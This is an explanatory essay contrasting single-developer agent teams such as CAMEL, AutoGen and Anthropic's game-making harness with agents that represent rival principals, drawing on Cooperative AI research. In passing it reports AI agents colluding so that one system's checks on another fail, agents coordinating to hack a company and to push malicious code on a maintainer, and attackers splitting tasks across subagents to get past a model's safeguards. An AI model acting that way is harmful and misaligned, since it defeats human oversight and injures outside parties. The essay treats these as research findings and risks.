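# Two meanings of "multi-agent" in AI: one developer's agent teams and agents with conflicting interests

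## What makes several AI agents a team, and what gives them conflicting interests?

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that act in a shared environment, where each agent's results depend partly on what the others do. Researchers have studied such systems since the 1980s. Since 2023 the agents have often been language models, programs that produce text and, given the right tools, can also run code or send messages. The term "multi-agent" now covers two arrangements that look similar from the outside. In one, a developer sets up several agents to do one job. In the other, agents act for different people who want different things.

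Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described an example of the first kind in a 2026 engineering post. One of its developers asked, in a single sentence, for a program for making retro video games. A planner agent expanded the sentence into a specification of 16 features, spread over ten rounds of work. Before each round, a generator agent and an evaluator agent had to agree on a contract defining what would count as finished, which the post describes as having been "negotiated". The contract for the third round had 27 criteria. The generator wrote the code, and the evaluator then clicked through the running program as a user would and graded it. If any grade fell below a threshold, the round failed and the generator received a list of faults. All three agents ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. The run cost more than 20 times as much as one with a single agent, but it produced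 a game the developer could play, while the single agent's game did not respond to input.

The second kind appears in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an account of a week-long market in which 69 employees each had a Claude agent buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price, and their answers went into their agents' instructions. After that no human intervened. One agent asked about $75 for a ten-year-old folding bicycle. Another, acting for an employee who wanted a bicycle, offered $55. The seller's agent proposed $65, and the buyer's agent accepted. These two agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.5.

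In both cases, copies of one model exchanged proposals and agreed on terms. But each dollar added to the bicycle's price goes from the buyer to the seller. When a line is added to the contract between generator and evaluator, the same developer supplies the extra computing time and gets a better program.

### Agents and principals

In AI, an agent is a system that observes, decides and acts. Most of the agents discussed here are language models that a developer has given instructions (the prompt), some memory, and tools such as a web browser. A principal is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and whose interests it should serve.

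*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), which proposes a protocol for agents with different owners, distinguishes the two arrangements by their principals. A system has a single principal if every agent in it is accountable, directly or indirectly, to the same one. It has multiple principals if at least two independent principals each have an agent in it and none of them has authority over the others' agents. The distinction matters most when agents disagree. If the generator and the evaluator cannot agree, the developer can decide. Nobody has that authority over an ordinary buyer and seller, who must reach agreement, accept an arbiter or walk away.

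Orchestration means deciding when each agent runs, what it sees and where its output goes. Developers do this with software called an orchestration framework. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a page of guidance for developers, recommends multi-agent workflows when specialists should handle different parts of a job. It presents the first design choice as which agent is responsible for the final answer the user sees. The page describes agents working as a team, with no second party that has a competing claim on the answer.

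The word "principal" is also used more loosely. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies it to a supervising agent that assigns subtasks to other agents. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, uses the word similarly. Its three types of principal are Anthropic, the operators who build products on the models, and the users of those products. When Claude directs subagents, it counts as their operator or user. The looser use suits questions about whether a subordinate agent reports truthfully to its supervisor. But the supervising agent also has instructions from someone, and this chain of instructions eventually leads back to a person or an organisation. Whether several agents form a team depends on whether their chains lead back to the same one.

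### Three kinds of game

Game theory has terms for the difference between the bicycle and the contract. A game is any situation in which several players make choices and the result for each depends on the choices of the others. A payoff measures how good a result is for one player. When an AI agent plays for somebody, the relevant payoff is normally the principal's, so the seller's agent has done well if the seller gets a good price. An agent might instead pursue some goal of its own, but that would be a conflict between the agent and its principal, which is a different problem from a conflict between principals.

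*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out a research programme called cooperative AI. It sorts games by how closely the players' payoffs move together.

In a game of pure common interest, whatever raises one player's payoff raises everyone's. Two people carrying a sofa down a staircase are in this position, since neither gains if the other stumbles. Their common interest removes the motive to work against each other, but they can still fail for other reasons. One may turn left where the other turns right, or neither may have measured the door.

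In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a driver who is waiting for a parking space and blocking the cars behind. The driver would happily let them past if none of them would take the space. Everybody would be better off if the others drove by and kept going, but each of them has a reason to stop. The bicycle sale is also a mixed-motive game, because both sides prefer a sale at $65 to no sale but have opposing interests over the exact price.

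In a game of pure conflict, such as chess, a gain for one player always means a loss for the other. Dafoe and colleagues think such cases are rare outside settings like board games. With three players, two can usually gain by joining forces. Even with two players who have two options each, the possible rankings of the four outcomes yield 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. So when people speak of AI agents with conflicting interests, they nearly always mean agents with mixed motives, which deal with each other because they also have something to gain from each other.

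The kind of game also depends on which players one looks at. Dafoe and colleagues point out that in a contest between two teams, such as Capture the Flag, the players within each team have purely common interests. The owner of the bicycle might have used three agents, one to value it, one to write the advertisement and one to haggle. The three would have been a team, but the haggling agent would still have faced an opponent.

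### Models, roles and principals

Whether agents have conflicting interests depends directly on how many principals (the people or organizations they act for) a system has, though the connection is looser than one might expect. The number of models running and the roles assigned in their prompts are easy to confuse with the number of principals, but they have no direct bearing on whether interests conflict.

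One trained model can run as many agents at once, each with its own instructions. Sharing a model doesn't determine whether they are on the same side, just as two lawyers from the same law school can oppose each other in court. *Claude's Constitution* anticipates that Claude may negotiate for one person against an agent, possibly another Claude, that represents someone else. It asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. The document states what Anthropic intends and doesn't prove how the models behave, though the haggling over the bicycle is consistent with it.

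Using different models does not create the conflict either, although it can change who wins. Anthropic ran its market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus. The folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was the seller and $65 when Opus was. Across items that sold more than once, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. The volunteers were colleagues at one company and the market was not especially competitive, so the size of the gap may not hold elsewhere. Still, the case shows that when interests are divided, a weak negotiator costs its own principal money and makes another principal richer, whereas a weak coder on a team makes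 the product worse for the one principal who ordered it.

Conflicting interests can arise with only one agent. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) considers a single agent that serves several users as independent principals, where an action may benefit some of them and harm others. A simple example would be an assistant that handles a whole department's bookings for its one good meeting room, since the people it serves compete for the same room.

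Roles can also mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting conflict where there is none. Anthropic used a separate evaluator as a critic because it had found that agents tend to praise their own work, and that it was much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of itself. Anthropic still had to tune the evaluator over several rounds, since early versions would find a real fault and then approve the work anyway. The finished evaluator opposes the generator in that it looks for reasons to reject its work, but nobody gains from a bad program. The developer wants faults found and sound work passed, and both agents' jobs serve that end.

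One way to tell a role from an interest is to imagine one person doing both jobs. Someone who writes a program and then tests it may test it badly, but doesn't betray anyone. Someone who sets the price for both the buyer and the seller of a bicycle has two clients and cannot get the best price for each. Another sign is whether an agent would lose anything by sharing what it knows. The generator loses nothing by letting the evaluator read every file, but the seller's agent would lose a lot by revealing the lowest price its owner will accept.

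A developer can, however, give agents in opposing roles opposing payoffs. Anthropic's developer took the idea of the pair from generative adversarial networks, an older technique that trains two networks against each other. One network learns to produce convincing fakes, the other learns to spot them, and each scores when the other fails. The game-maker system kept the two roles but dropped the opposing scores, so a bug that the evaluator missed hurt the developer and benefited no one.

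Specialists can overlook this too. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) defines competitive systems as those whose agents have conflicting objectives. It includes multi-agent debate, in which agents argue opposite sides of a question to refine the answer. But if one developer runs both debaters to get the right answer, the developer benefits whichever side wins. Such a debate meets the survey's definition only if the developer also rewards each debater for winning.

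Having more than one principal makes a conflict of interest possible but does not guarantee it. The leading example in *MPAC* concerns Alice and Bob, two engineers on the same software team. Alice's agent tries to repair a security fault in certain files while Bob's agent tries to reorganise the same files, and each may overwrite the other's work. Qian and colleagues count this as a multi-principal case because neither engineer controls the other's agent. But Alice and Bob presumably both want working software, and the problem between their agents looks more like poor coordination than opposed interests. Their employer could also tell both of them what to do, and if one takes the employer as the principal, the two agents are a badly organised team. Counting principals therefore involves a judgement about who has authority over whom, and the count does not show how far the principals disagree.

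### The charge of conflation

One objection to the term "multi-agent" is that it covers both teams and agents with conflicting interests, which leads people to apply conclusions about one to the other. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, complain that much work on language-model "multi-agent systems" borrows the older field's terms without its principles: developers script the agents' roles in prompts, and an orchestrator or a fixed workflow makes them cooperate. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, makes a similar complaint about the newer buzzwords. Neither complaint is mainly about the number of principals, but confusing agents that serve one principal with agents that serve several could have practical consequences. Suppose a model does well in tests as a member of a team: it shares what it finds, keeps to the agreed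 plan and reports faults in full. A company reads that the model is good at multi-agent cooperation and sends it to bargain with a supplier's agent. Its habit of sharing everything could give away the company's position, and its candour about bugs is poor evidence of whether it would disclose a fault in something it was trying to sell. The risk of such a mistake is greater if most experience comes from teams. Most present-day cases are teams under a single principal, according to *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, in which Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and other funders invite research proposals. Still, people can use one word for both without confusing them. Dafoe and colleagues included games of pure common interest in Cooperative AI from the start, and some of what researchers learn from teams may well apply to rivals.

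## What problem did Cooperative AI set out to study?

Cooperative AI began as a proposal for a new research field. In December 2020 Dafoe and seven colleagues set out its agenda for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Seven of the eight were at DeepMind. They wanted AI researchers to study situations in which agents can improve their joint welfare, but not easily. An agent's welfare here means how well it does by its own standards. Agents cooperate when they reach an outcome that benefits them all and that they could have missed.

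This definition covers both teams and rivals, since it does not require a conflict of interest. Two people carrying a sofa have a cooperation problem if they might drop it, and so do the buyer and seller of a bicycle if they might fail to agree on a price. Dafoe and colleagues' examples range from cars changing lanes to pandemics. Countries would gain from developing vaccines together, but they would first have to agree on who pays what, and then trust each other to report outbreaks and to share supplies in a crisis. The eight researchers asked for a precise scope because they feared that "Cooperative AI" would otherwise be confused with related phrases such as "trustworthy AI" and "beneficial AI". They did not foresee a confusion between teams and rivals.

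### Four capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues list four things that help agents cooperate: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They illustrate these four things with small games, which also show where conflicting interests start to matter.

In the paper's example of understanding, two researchers must each choose between problem C and problem D. The first is happy with either problem as long as they both work on it. The second prefers C whatever the first does. If the first researcher knows this, both choose C and get their best result. If not, the first may guess wrong and end up working alone. With the paper's payoffs, the first researcher should choose C only if they think the second is more than about 52% likely to choose it. Neither researcher gains from a wrong guess, and knowing the second's preference is enough for the first to avoid one.

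Communication helps in the Stag Hunt, where both players know all the payoffs. Two hunters get 1 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 0, and one who hunts the stag alone loses 1.2. Each hunter should therefore choose the stag only if more than about 55% sure that the other will. If one says "stag" and the other believes it, both will hunt the stag, because the speaker then gets the most by doing as promised.

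Talking works less well in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight towards each other. Each would rather swerve than crash, but wants the other to swerve. If one driver announces that it will drive straight, the other can pretend not to hear. If a driver could credibly commit to driving straight, the other would swerve, because swerving would give it a payoff of 0.5 and crashing would give it 0.

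Commitment matters most in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets 1.5 and leaves the other with −0.5. Defecting therefore gets a player 0.5 more whatever the other does, so two players who understand the game perfectly and talk at length still have a reason to defect. But suppose one player can make a binding promise to cooperate if, and only if, the other does. The other player then gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, and so cooperates. Institutions can have a similar effect by changing the game. For example, a court can enforce a contract, or the players may have to meet again and so have a reputation to protect.

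Understanding and communication are as useful to teams as they are to rivals. Commitment is mostly useful when someone would otherwise be tempted to break a promise. Dafoe and colleagues mention one exception, in which a large firm commits to a technical standard so that everyone else knows what to adopt. In their account of institutions, a convention such as driving on the left is enough when interests coincide, but people with conflicting interests also need rewards and penalties to keep each other to the rule. An agent would therefore probably learn a good deal about cooperation from working in a team, but little about how to deal with someone who has a reason to mislead it.

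### Which games had AI researchers neglected?

Cooperative AI was proposed as a new field largely because machine learning had concentrated on games in which nobody can cooperate. Its best-known multiplayer successes were in chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. Two-player games of this kind are convenient for researchers because a player can find a strategy with the best guaranteed result against any opponent. A developer can therefore train a strong chess program without knowing whom it will play. Cooperation offers no such guarantee because the right choice depends on what others do. For example, driving on the left is dangerous where everyone else drives on the right.

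Dafoe and colleagues offered two pieces of evidence that this focus was lopsided. One was a count of the 144 games in which two players have two options each. Each player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, which makes 576 pairs of rankings, but every game appears four times because swapping the names of either player's options doesn't change the game. Each ranking by the first player has one exact reverse, so 24 pairs, or 6 distinct games, are pure conflict. Another 6 are games of pure common interest, in which the two players' rankings are identical. The other 132 games, about 92%, have mixed motives.

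The count supports the claim that pure conflict is a special case. By the same count, pure common interest is an equally special case, which Dafoe and colleagues do not dwell on. But a list of possible games is little evidence of how often each one occurs. People who build AI systems don't choose at random from the 144 games, and a developer who gives every agent the same goal has deliberately chosen one of the 6 games of pure common interest.

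The other evidence was a citation analysis. Dafoe and colleagues used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort papers about multi-agent problems by the kind of interests involved, then looked at which of these papers other researchers cited. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (where a system learns by trial and error from rewards), around 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on conflicting interests. The share was 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

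Dafoe and colleagues call the keywords a rough proxy. A paper that mentions chess may use it only as an example, and papers about conflict may be easier to find by keyword than papers about teamwork. The gap between the fields is wide enough that some of it is probably real. But the comparison shows only that machine-learning researchers paid more attention to pure conflict than others did, not whether they neglected teams, mixed motives or both. Dafoe and colleagues concluded that there was room for more work on both teams and mixed motives.

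The Cooperative AI agenda welcomed reinforcement learning's turn towards games of pure common interest, such as Hanabi, a card game in which players share one score and see everyone's cards except their own, and Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen together. It predicted that much future research would be of this kind and called for work on mixed motives to complement it, because problems of trust, deception and commitment arise only when interests partly conflict. Someone who studies how a team of agents divides up a programming task can therefore fairly claim to work on a problem in the agenda.

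### Horizontal and vertical coordination

The agenda also contains a narrower statement, which critics of the broad use of "multi-agent" can cite just as fairly. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish vertical from horizontal coordination. Vertical coordination is between a principal and the agent that should serve it, such as the bicycle's owner and the Claude agent that sold it. The principal's wishes take priority, and the difficulty is making the agent follow them. Horizontal coordination is between two or more principals whose preferences all count, such as the owner and the buyer. Dafoe and colleagues write that "the heart of Cooperative AI" lies in horizontal problems.

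Dafoe and colleagues used the distinction to separate their field from AI alignment, the study of how to shape AI systems' preferences so that the systems pursue what people intend. Cooperative AI takes the agents' basic preferences as given and studies how the agents can do well together. If alignment succeeds, a person and their machine have a pure common interest, which Dafoe and colleagues call an edge case among cooperation problems. They expected people to hand over more and more of the horizontal work to AI systems as well. Fully self-driving cars, for instance, would settle between themselves what drivers now settle by gestures and eye contact.

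Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one. Even if both agents in the bicycle sale served their owners perfectly, the owners would still want different prices.

An agent team fits neither description well. Its members may work side by side, which looks horizontal, but only one principal's preferences count. The team is closer to several vertical relationships with the same person at the top, except that the agents must also avoid getting in each other's way. Dafoe and colleagues were writing before teams of language-model agents became common, and they were distinguishing their field from alignment, so their remark about the heart of the field was not about such teams. Their reason for it still applies, however. They observed that researchers who assume one clear principal tend to give less attention to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment. A developer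 who assigns roles to a planner, a generator and an evaluator can usually ignore most of these too.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The agenda led to the creation of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer*, the foundation dates its founding to 2021 and mentions a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures. Its first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), covers agent teams more clearly than the agenda did. The agenda lists the skills that cooperation needs, while the report lists the ways in which groups of agents can fail and sorts them by whether the agents have the same objectives and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

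Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same objective. Under Hammond and colleagues' strict definition, two agents share an objective if they win a prize as a team or not at all, but not if each wants a prize that only one can have. People rarely meet this standard, since even footballers on the same side may care about who scores, but developers can meet it much more easily with software. Hammond and colleagues think such cases are most likely to arise when a single principal uses several agents on one task, perhaps because its parts must run at the same time or because one agent can take over if another fails. They include the ordinary agent team in this category.

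They also describe an experiment on miscoordination. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early language model, on American rules for making way for an emergency vehicle, which require drivers to pull over to the right. They trained a second copy on Indian rules, which require drivers to pull over to the left. Another model described pictures of traffic to both copies, which then chose what to do. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The high failure rate is unsurprising, since the researchers had taught the two models incompatible rules, and it isn't an estimate of how often real systems would clash. But the experiment does show that two agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate even when each follows a sensible rule.

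Hammond and colleagues expect such problems to become less common as AI improves. If agents have the same preferences and can communicate, one can announce its plan and the others can adjust to it, because the first has no reason to lie and the others have no reason to act against the plan. The researchers expect the remaining problems to arise when agents must act within a split second or when communicating would take too many resources.

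Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with mixed motives. The term is broader here than in ordinary speech, covering every outcome that the agents could have replaced with one that was better for some of them and worse for none. It includes wars, but also a failure to agree on the sale of a bicycle when both buyer and seller would have been happy with $65. Many conflicts come from social dilemmas, which Hammond and colleagues define as situations where selfish incentives diverge from the collective good. One of their examples is an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. The user gains a little freedom, but if everyone had such an assistant, nobody could get a table.

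Better AI won't necessarily solve this problem. A more capable assistant would book the tables faster. Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as capabilities grow, because they come from the agents' goals, and greater skill helps agents achieve those goals. This is probably the best argument for treating the two kinds of multi-agent system separately. A developer has much more reason to hope that the next model will fix a team's mistakes than that it will resolve a social dilemma.

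Collusion, the last of the three failures, is cooperation that somebody has good reason not to want. Dafoe and colleagues had already warned that their definition counts only the welfare of those who cooperate, so two companies fixing prices would count as cooperating well even though their customers lose. They still hypothesized that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm, partly because gains in the ability to threaten others tend to cancel out when everybody has them, while gains in the ability to cooperate add up. This argument depends heavily on the gains being widely shared. Hammond and colleagues treat collusion as a failure in its own right. Their examples include German petrol stations, where profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors after stations adopted automatic pricing software.

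Collusion can also happen within a team. Most definitions assume that colluding parties are natural competitors, like the petrol stations, but Hammond and colleagues also include agents that share an interest their principal did not intend. Many methods for making AI safe depend on one system checking another, and these methods fail if the two collude. In the game-making system, the developer wanted the generator and the evaluator to agree on what counted as finished. But if both had somehow come to value a quick finish over a working program, they could have agreed to pass a broken game.

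A single developer's team can therefore suffer from miscoordination and collusion, but it is largely protected from conflict as long as the developer has given all the agents the same objective. Hammond and colleagues also discuss seven risk factors that are mostly independent of the agents' incentives, such as private information and the spread of errors through a network, and so can affect agents whether or not they share an objective.

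### What the Cooperative AI Foundation pays for

The Cooperative AI Foundation has favoured work on conflicting interests more openly in its funding than the 2020 agenda did. In *Research Grants 2025* (2025), it told applicants that the most important failures of cooperation occur between agents with different objectives, so it was "significantly less likely" to rate work on fully cooperative settings as having a high impact. It would generally not consider projects on aligning one artificial agent with one person. It also preferred work that could help on a very large scale over narrower applications such as coordination between self-driving vehicles, although self-driving vehicles had been the first example in the 2020 agenda.

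The rule lowers the score of a project on agent teams without excluding it, and it reflects one funder's judgement about where its money would do most good. The foundation's grants up to then had ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, so it had reason to be selective. It also tries to avoid funding work that would soon happen anyway, such as research with commercial value. Research on agent teams often has such value, because a company whose agents get in each other's way pays for the wasted computing itself and has a strong reason to fix them. When agents from many companies overload a shared service, no single company bears the whole cost.

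The emphasis in 2026 is slightly different. In June, the Cooperative AI Foundation announced up to $10 million for research on large numbers of interacting agents deployed by many different actors (*$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, 2026). The money is for test environments, the study of agent networks, ways for agents to establish identity and reputation, and methods of oversight. To judge a proposal's likely impact, the foundation and its partners ask whether it would improve the understanding or control of risks from multi-principal systems, and whether a market or incentive failure makes companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves.

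The 2025 rule was about different objectives, while the 2026 call is about different principals. The two usually occur together, but not always. Alice and Bob, the engineers whose agents edited the same files, are separate principals with much the same goal, so their problem fits the 2026 call better than the 2025 rule. A laboratory that runs a simulated market by itself and rewards each agent for its own profit has agents with different objectives but only one principal. Its work would fit the 2026 call only if the results also applied to markets with real, separate owners.

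The foundation's staff also still worry about agents on the same side. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), a post on the foundation's blog, Anderson discusses three recent cases that he considers importantly multi-agent. In one, a large group of OpenAI's agents secretly coordinated to hack another company. In another, Anthropic's agents coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. In the third, a group of hackers divided an attack among subagents to get around a model's safeguards. In all three, the agents worked together and the harm fell on people outside the group, so the closest match in Hammond and colleagues' terms is collusion, rather than a failure by rival principals' agents to strike a deal. One of Anderson's lessons is that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent seems safe by itself, and this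 can be true of a team with a single owner.

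## How do orchestration frameworks work, and whose goals do their agents serve?

CAMEL and AutoGen are orchestration frameworks from 2023. CAMEL gives two agents fixed roles in a conversation, while AutoGen lets developers design their own conversations between agents. In both, all the agents normally work toward a goal that one person or organisation has chosen. The same is true of the agent teams that Anthropic and OpenAI offered in 2026, although those agents decide far more for themselves.

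### CAMEL's user and assistant

Language models of early 2023 could help with complicated tasks, but a person had to keep telling them what to do next. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that this is hard for people who don't know the subject. Someone who has never traded shares would struggle to guide a model through writing a trading program. The paper therefore used a second model to give the instructions.

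A run starts with a person's rough idea and two roles. In the main example, the idea is a program that trades on the stock market, and the roles are a stock trader and a Python programmer. An agent called the task specifier then turns the idea into a specific task. Here it proposed a program that would search social media for positive or negative comments about a particular stock and trade accordingly. Li and colleagues added this step because people without expertise may find it hard to write a precise task. As a result, a model also fills in much of the goal. The person wanted a trading program, and the task specifier added the use of social media.

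Two agents, both running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, then do the work. The "AI user" plays the trader and gives instructions, and the "AI assistant" plays the programmer and carries them out. The person who had the idea normally takes no further part. In the example, the AI user first asked for the necessary Python libraries. The assistant named five, gave the commands for installing them and asked for the next request. The AI user then told the assistant to import the libraries, set up access to Twitter, and so on, one instruction at a time.

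Li and colleagues write the procedure as two equations. Mₜ is the list of all instructions and solutions up to step t, and U and A are the AI user and the AI assistant:

Iₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ = A(Mₜ, Iₜ₊₁)

In each round, the AI user reads the record of the conversation so far and writes a new instruction. The assistant then reads the record and the new instruction and writes a solution. The program adds both to the record. The order never changes, and neither agent can send a private message. Each agent has its own prompt, but Li and colleagues made the two prompts as similar as they could, and both contain the task and the two roles. This design would not suit agents representing a buyer and a seller, because each would have a price to keep secret.

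The AI user decides when the task is finished and ends the conversation by replying with a fixed marker. In case that never happens, Li and colleagues also made the program stop the conversation if the AI user gives no instruction for three rounds, if the assistant starts giving instructions, or if either agent reaches the model's limit on text length. The program also stops after 40 messages to save money, since the models reread the whole conversation at each turn and the cost grows with the square of its length.

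Both prompts contain the sentence "We share a common interest in collaborating to successfully complete a task." Li and colleagues study only such settings, which they call cooperative. A real trader could disagree with a hired programmer about the fee, the deadline and who owns the code. In CAMEL neither agent gets paid, and only one person wants the program. The sentence in the prompts correctly describes this situation but doesn't create it, and it would have been false in the prompts of the two agents that haggled over the bicycle.

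Li and colleagues had a model generate 50 roles for the assistant, 50 for the user and ten tasks for each pairing, which gave 25,000 conversations. The agents' shared task was to build a program or write a plan, but for most of the conversations in the study, nobody wanted the finished product. The agents served the researchers' goal of collecting conversations as material for studying and training other models.

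### Why CAMEL's failures were not conflicts of interest

Li and colleagues report four common failures, some of which look like quarrels or bad faith. In role flipping, the assistant starts giving orders and the AI user obeys. The assistant had no separate goal for the trading program that taking control would advance, so this was not the struggle for control it might be between people.

In another failure, the assistant repeats the instruction it has received. In a third, it sends what Li and colleagues call a flake reply, such as "I will do something", and then does nothing. Nobody has given the assistant a reason to save effort, and an empty reply does not advance the shared task. By contrast, an employee who did this might be avoiding work, which would be a real conflict with the employer, who pays for the effort the employee saves.

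The last failure is an endless loop in which the two agents keep thanking each other or saying goodbye. In some cases their messages showed that they had noticed the loop, but they could not get out of it. Neither agent gains anything from another goodbye, so the loop is not a social dilemma, although it looks a little like one.

Li and colleagues addressed these problems mainly by changing the prompts. They told the agents never to flip roles, required the assistant to begin each reply with a solution and end it by asking for the next request, and gave the AI user a marker for ending the conversation. Clearer rules are a natural remedy when agents share a goal and one has misunderstood what to do. The prompts could not prevent every failure, so the program also has automatic limits.

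Agents with a common interest can still work on a harmful task. Li and colleagues also used CAMEL to simulate malicious applications and illustrate the risks of such systems.

### AutoGen and the programmed conversation

CAMEL's conversations always have the same structure. Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) designed *AutoGen* to let developers choose the structure. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which released AutoGen as free software.

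Wu and colleagues call AutoGen's basic unit a conversable agent. It can receive a message, act on it and reply, and it keeps a record of the messages it has sent and received. Its replies may come from a language model, a person or a tool that runs code. AutoGen comes with two ready-made kinds of agent. The assistant agent uses a language model to propose solutions, and the user proxy agent asks a person for input or runs the assistant's code. In a typical pair, the assistant writes a program, the user proxy runs it and sends back the output or error message, and the assistant corrects its mistakes.

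Once the developer starts the conversation, an auto-reply mechanism keeps the pair going. An agent that receives a message automatically replies to the sender unless a stopping condition applies, so the system needs no separate controller to decide who speaks next. The developer can change this pattern by writing a custom reply function, for example one that makes an agent consult a third agent before it answers.

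Wu and colleagues call this way of building software conversation programming. A developer decides what each agent does when a message arrives and under what conditions. Some of these decisions are written in ordinary code, such as a maximum number of automatic replies or a setting for how often the program asks a person for input. Others are written in plain English in the prompts. The standard assistant's prompt, for instance, includes instructions to fix its errors and to write "TERMINATE" when everything is done. Wu and colleagues warn that language models don't follow every instruction perfectly, so other parts of the system have to catch the exceptions. For example, a reply limit set in code ends the run even if the model never writes "TERMINATE".

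The developer also decides what each agent sees. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a manager in the coffee business asks an agent called the Commander what would happen if a certain supplier could no longer ship to a certain roastery. The Commander asks a Writer agent for code to work out the answer, then asks a Safeguard agent whether the code is safe to run. If the Safeguard approves, the Commander runs the code and has the Writer explain the result. If not, the Commander sends the code back to the Writer with the objection. The Writer and the Safeguard deal only with the Commander, and each has its own memory. Wu and colleagues call the Safeguard a "virtual adversarial checker", but like the evaluator in Anthropic's game-making system, it is adversarial only in its role.

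For jobs with no obvious order of speaking, AutoGen offers a group chat. A manager agent chooses the next speaker, collects that agent's response and sends it to all the others, then chooses again. One test group had an engineer that wrote code, a critic that reviewed it, an executor that ran it and a user proxy that could bring in a person. The developer no longer fixes the order of speaking, but still picks the members and writes the prompt that a language model uses to choose among them.

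Wu and colleagues compared two versions of that prompt on 12 tasks with GPT-4. The group completed 11 tasks when the prompt treated the choice of speaker as role play, and 8 when the prompt was based purely on the task. The test was tiny and the models of 2023 have long been superseded, but it does show that the manager's choices can affect the result. In a negotiation, the two sides might well fight over who got to choose the speakers. The engineer and the critic have no such conflict, because the only result that counts is whether the user's task gets done.

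### Role pipelines and debates

Some systems of the same period had a fixed order built in for one kind of work. *AutoGen* describes two of them, BabyAGI and MetaGPT. BabyAGI has one agent that creates new tasks from the overall objective and the last result, another that prioritizes them, and a third that carries them out. MetaGPT gives copies of GPT different roles in a software project. ChatDev, also from 2023, casts its agents as the staff of a software company.

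A role pipeline saves the user from designing a team, but its developer has already decided what the team is for. When Wu and colleagues gave MetaGPT maths problems, it started developing software to solve them and usually never reached a solution. The agents were all following a procedure suited to a different job, and had no conflict with each other or with anyone else.

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model discuss a question before the system gives its answer. Wu and colleagues mention two versions from 2023, one by Liang and colleagues, who wanted to encourage more varied thinking, and one by Du and colleagues, who wanted to improve accuracy and reasoning. In both, the agents speak in a preset order, without tools or human participants.

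Wu and colleagues tried Liang and colleagues' version of debate on two difficult maths problems, three times each. By default, one agent argues for an answer, one argues against it and one moderates. Each run produced a single answer, which Wu and colleagues marked right or wrong, and all six were wrong. The result is weak evidence about present-day models, but the scoring shows that the debaters had no opposing payoffs, since neither had a score of its own.

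### More than one person in the conversation

Agents in an AutoGen system can serve different people. Wu and colleagues describe a system with two human participants, a student and an expert, each with an assistant agent. The student works on a problem with their assistant. If the assistant can't solve it, or the student isn't satisfied, the assistant writes a request to the expert. The expert answers with the help of their own assistant, and the reply goes back to the student's side.

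The student and the expert are separate people, but in the example they both want the student's problem solved. Wu and colleagues suggest an extension in which several students share one expert. The students' interests could easily conflict there, because each would have some reason to make their own question sound urgent. Wu and colleagues describe the extension as easy to build, but they don't discuss whose question the expert should answer first.

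Another AutoGen example involves outright conflict. Wu and colleagues built a chess game whose players can be language models, people or one of each, so AutoGen can run a game between two people with directly opposed goals. The players talk as they play, and a separate board agent checks that every move is legal. Each player's exchanges with the board agent are hidden from the opponent.

The board agent is a small example of what Dafoe and colleagues call an institution, since it enforces rules that both players need. When Wu and colleagues removed it and instead told the players in their prompts to make legal moves, illegal moves disrupted the game. Wu and colleagues attribute such moves to the models' tendency to make things up rather than to cheating. The check would have been useful in either case, so a tool built for honest mistakes might also help against dishonest opponents.

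AutoGen only passes messages between agents, so the people behind them can have shared or conflicting goals. But a developer who puts all the agents in one program can write every prompt, choose what each agent sees and end the conversation at any time. That may not matter to two chess players, but a company is unlikely to want its bargaining agent to run inside its supplier's program. The arrangement can still work if both sides trust whoever runs it, as in Anthropic's week-long market.

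### The lead agent takes over

Since 2023, developers have handed much of the work of organising a team to the models. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the system behind Claude's Research feature, which searches the web and a user's documents. A lead agent plans how to answer the user's question and creates subagents to investigate different parts of it at the same time. It gives each subagent an objective, a format for its findings, advice on tools and sources, and limits on what to cover. After the subagents report back, the lead agent decides whether it has enough information or should create more of them. When it has enough, it passes the material to another agent, which adds citations before the user receives the report.

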